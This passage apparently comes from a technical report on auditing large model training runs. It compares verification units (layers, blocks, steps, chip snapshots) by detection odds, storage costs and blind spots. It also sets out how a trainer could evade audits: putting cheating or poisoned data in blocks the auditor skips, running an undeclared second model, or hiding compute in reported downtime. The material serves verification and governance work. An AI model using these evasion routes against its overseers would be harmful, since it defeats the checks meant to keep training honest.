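| Unit | Units in the run | Units checked | Chance of finding one altered layer | Chance of finding ten altered layers side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole step | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Ten layers of one step | 10 million | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
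| One layer of one step | 100 million | 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

(The ten altered layers are assumed to fill one ten-layer block exactly.) In every row, the altered layer lies in one unit, and the auditor checks one unit in a thousand. Smaller units raise the chance of detection only when they divide a change into several pieces that the auditor can find separately. Jin and colleagues calculate that when a trainer alters a fifth of the model's parameters in one step, reducing the blocks from four layers to two raises the chance of detection with a 30 percent sample from 51 to 76 percent.

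Checking a small block also takes a larger share of the data than of the computation. One layer of the invented model has 48 gigabytes of weights and optimizer state. To repeat its part of a training step, the auditor also needs the activations from the layer below and the gradients from the layer above. For 16 million tokens, the activations and gradients each take 524 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. Checking one layer therefore takes about a hundredth of the computation of a whole step, but almost a quarter of the data.

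Splitting the model into ten-layer blocks gives 11 boundaries, and the activations and gradients at each boundary take up about a terabyte per step. Storing them for every step of the run would take 11.5 exabytes, more than twice as much as storing all the full states. AFTune's way of storing blocks suits fine-tuning, where batches are small. In a large pre-training run, the trainer would do better to keep hashes of the boundary values and recompute the values when the auditor asks for them.

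An auditor who suspects a particular problem can choose which blocks to check. Jin and colleagues advise clients who fear poisoned data to check the blocks that read the training texts. They calculate that if the trainer replaced a tenth of the texts, checking 10 percent of these blocks would catch it 97.8 percent of the time, compared with 35.9 percent for checking 20 percent of all blocks.

This works only if the trainer doesn't know the auditor's preference. A trainer who did know could process the declared texts honestly in the first block and continue with the results of other texts in the second. The mismatch would then be in a block the auditor doesn't check.

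### An undeclared second run

Suppose the trainer reports the declared run accurately but also trains a second model on another 16,000 GPUs. Checking the declared run will never reveal the second model, whatever the unit or sampling rate.

An audit that starts from the chips can find the second run quickly. If the trainer owns 100,000 GPUs, that run occupies 16 percent of them. Under Shavit's proposal, each chip would save a snapshot of its weights every ten days on average, so almost every chip involved in a 69-day run would save at least one. If the register of chips is complete and their firmware is intact, inspecting 14 random chips would have about a 91 percent chance of finding unexplained weights.

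The trainer might also train another model on the declared cluster. Llama's training was productive for more than 90 percent of the elapsed time, and interruptions and restarts took up the rest. If the trainer in the invented run reported 10 percent of the time as lost but used it for another model, that model could receive about 4 × 10^24 operations, a ninth of the declared run's compute. The records of the declared steps would still be correct, so the auditor would need separate evidence that the GPUs were idle during the gaps.

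### The units side by side

Storage figures in the table are for the invented run.

| Unit and method | What the trainer stores | Who repeats what | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply-adds behind sampled tensor entries, proved in zero knowledge | 19 GB of hashes and 80 TB of recent weights | The trainer reruns a challenged step and proves the sampled entries | The challenged tensors contain no widespread changes | Changes to a few entries, and everything the auditor did not challenge |
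| Kernel, logged at launch | A record of every launch | Nobody | The GPU launched approved programs in permitted places | Which data the programs processed, and whether the trainer altered the logging software |
| Operator, after a dispute | 100 checkpoints, 480 TB | A second trainer repeats the run; the referee recomputes at most one operator | The accepted result is correct if one trainer was honest | Everything, if nobody honest repeats the run |
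| Block of layers, replayed in a TEE | Checkpoints and boundary values, or hashes from which to confirm them | A TEE recomputes sampled blocks | The sampled blocks follow from their recorded inputs, within a tolerance | Changes confined to unsampled blocks |
| Single step, replayed from memory | Hashes only | A program on the trainer's machine repeats sampled steps | The sampled steps followed the declared procedure | Rare improper steps, and whether the program is intact |
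| Single step, with every step proved | Commitments and proofs | Nobody; the trainer proves each step | Every step satisfied the equations | What the committed data contain; proving is far too slow at this size |
| Segment of 1,000 steps, replayed | 4.8 PB of checkpoints | The auditor repeats sampled segments | Each sampled end state follows from its start state, within a tolerance | Small changes within the tolerance, and cheating concentrated in other segments |
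| Whole run, attested by hardware | Signed hashes of the program, data and final model | Nobody | The approved program ran on the hashed data, if the hardware is sound | Errors in the program, and stolen signing keys |
| Data centre, through chip snapshots and network records | Hashes of weights and traffic, with the data behind them | The trainer explains sampled hashes, and both sides replay parts of the work | Large undeclared work on the watched chips is unlikely | Small jobs, and chips or sites that nobody watches |
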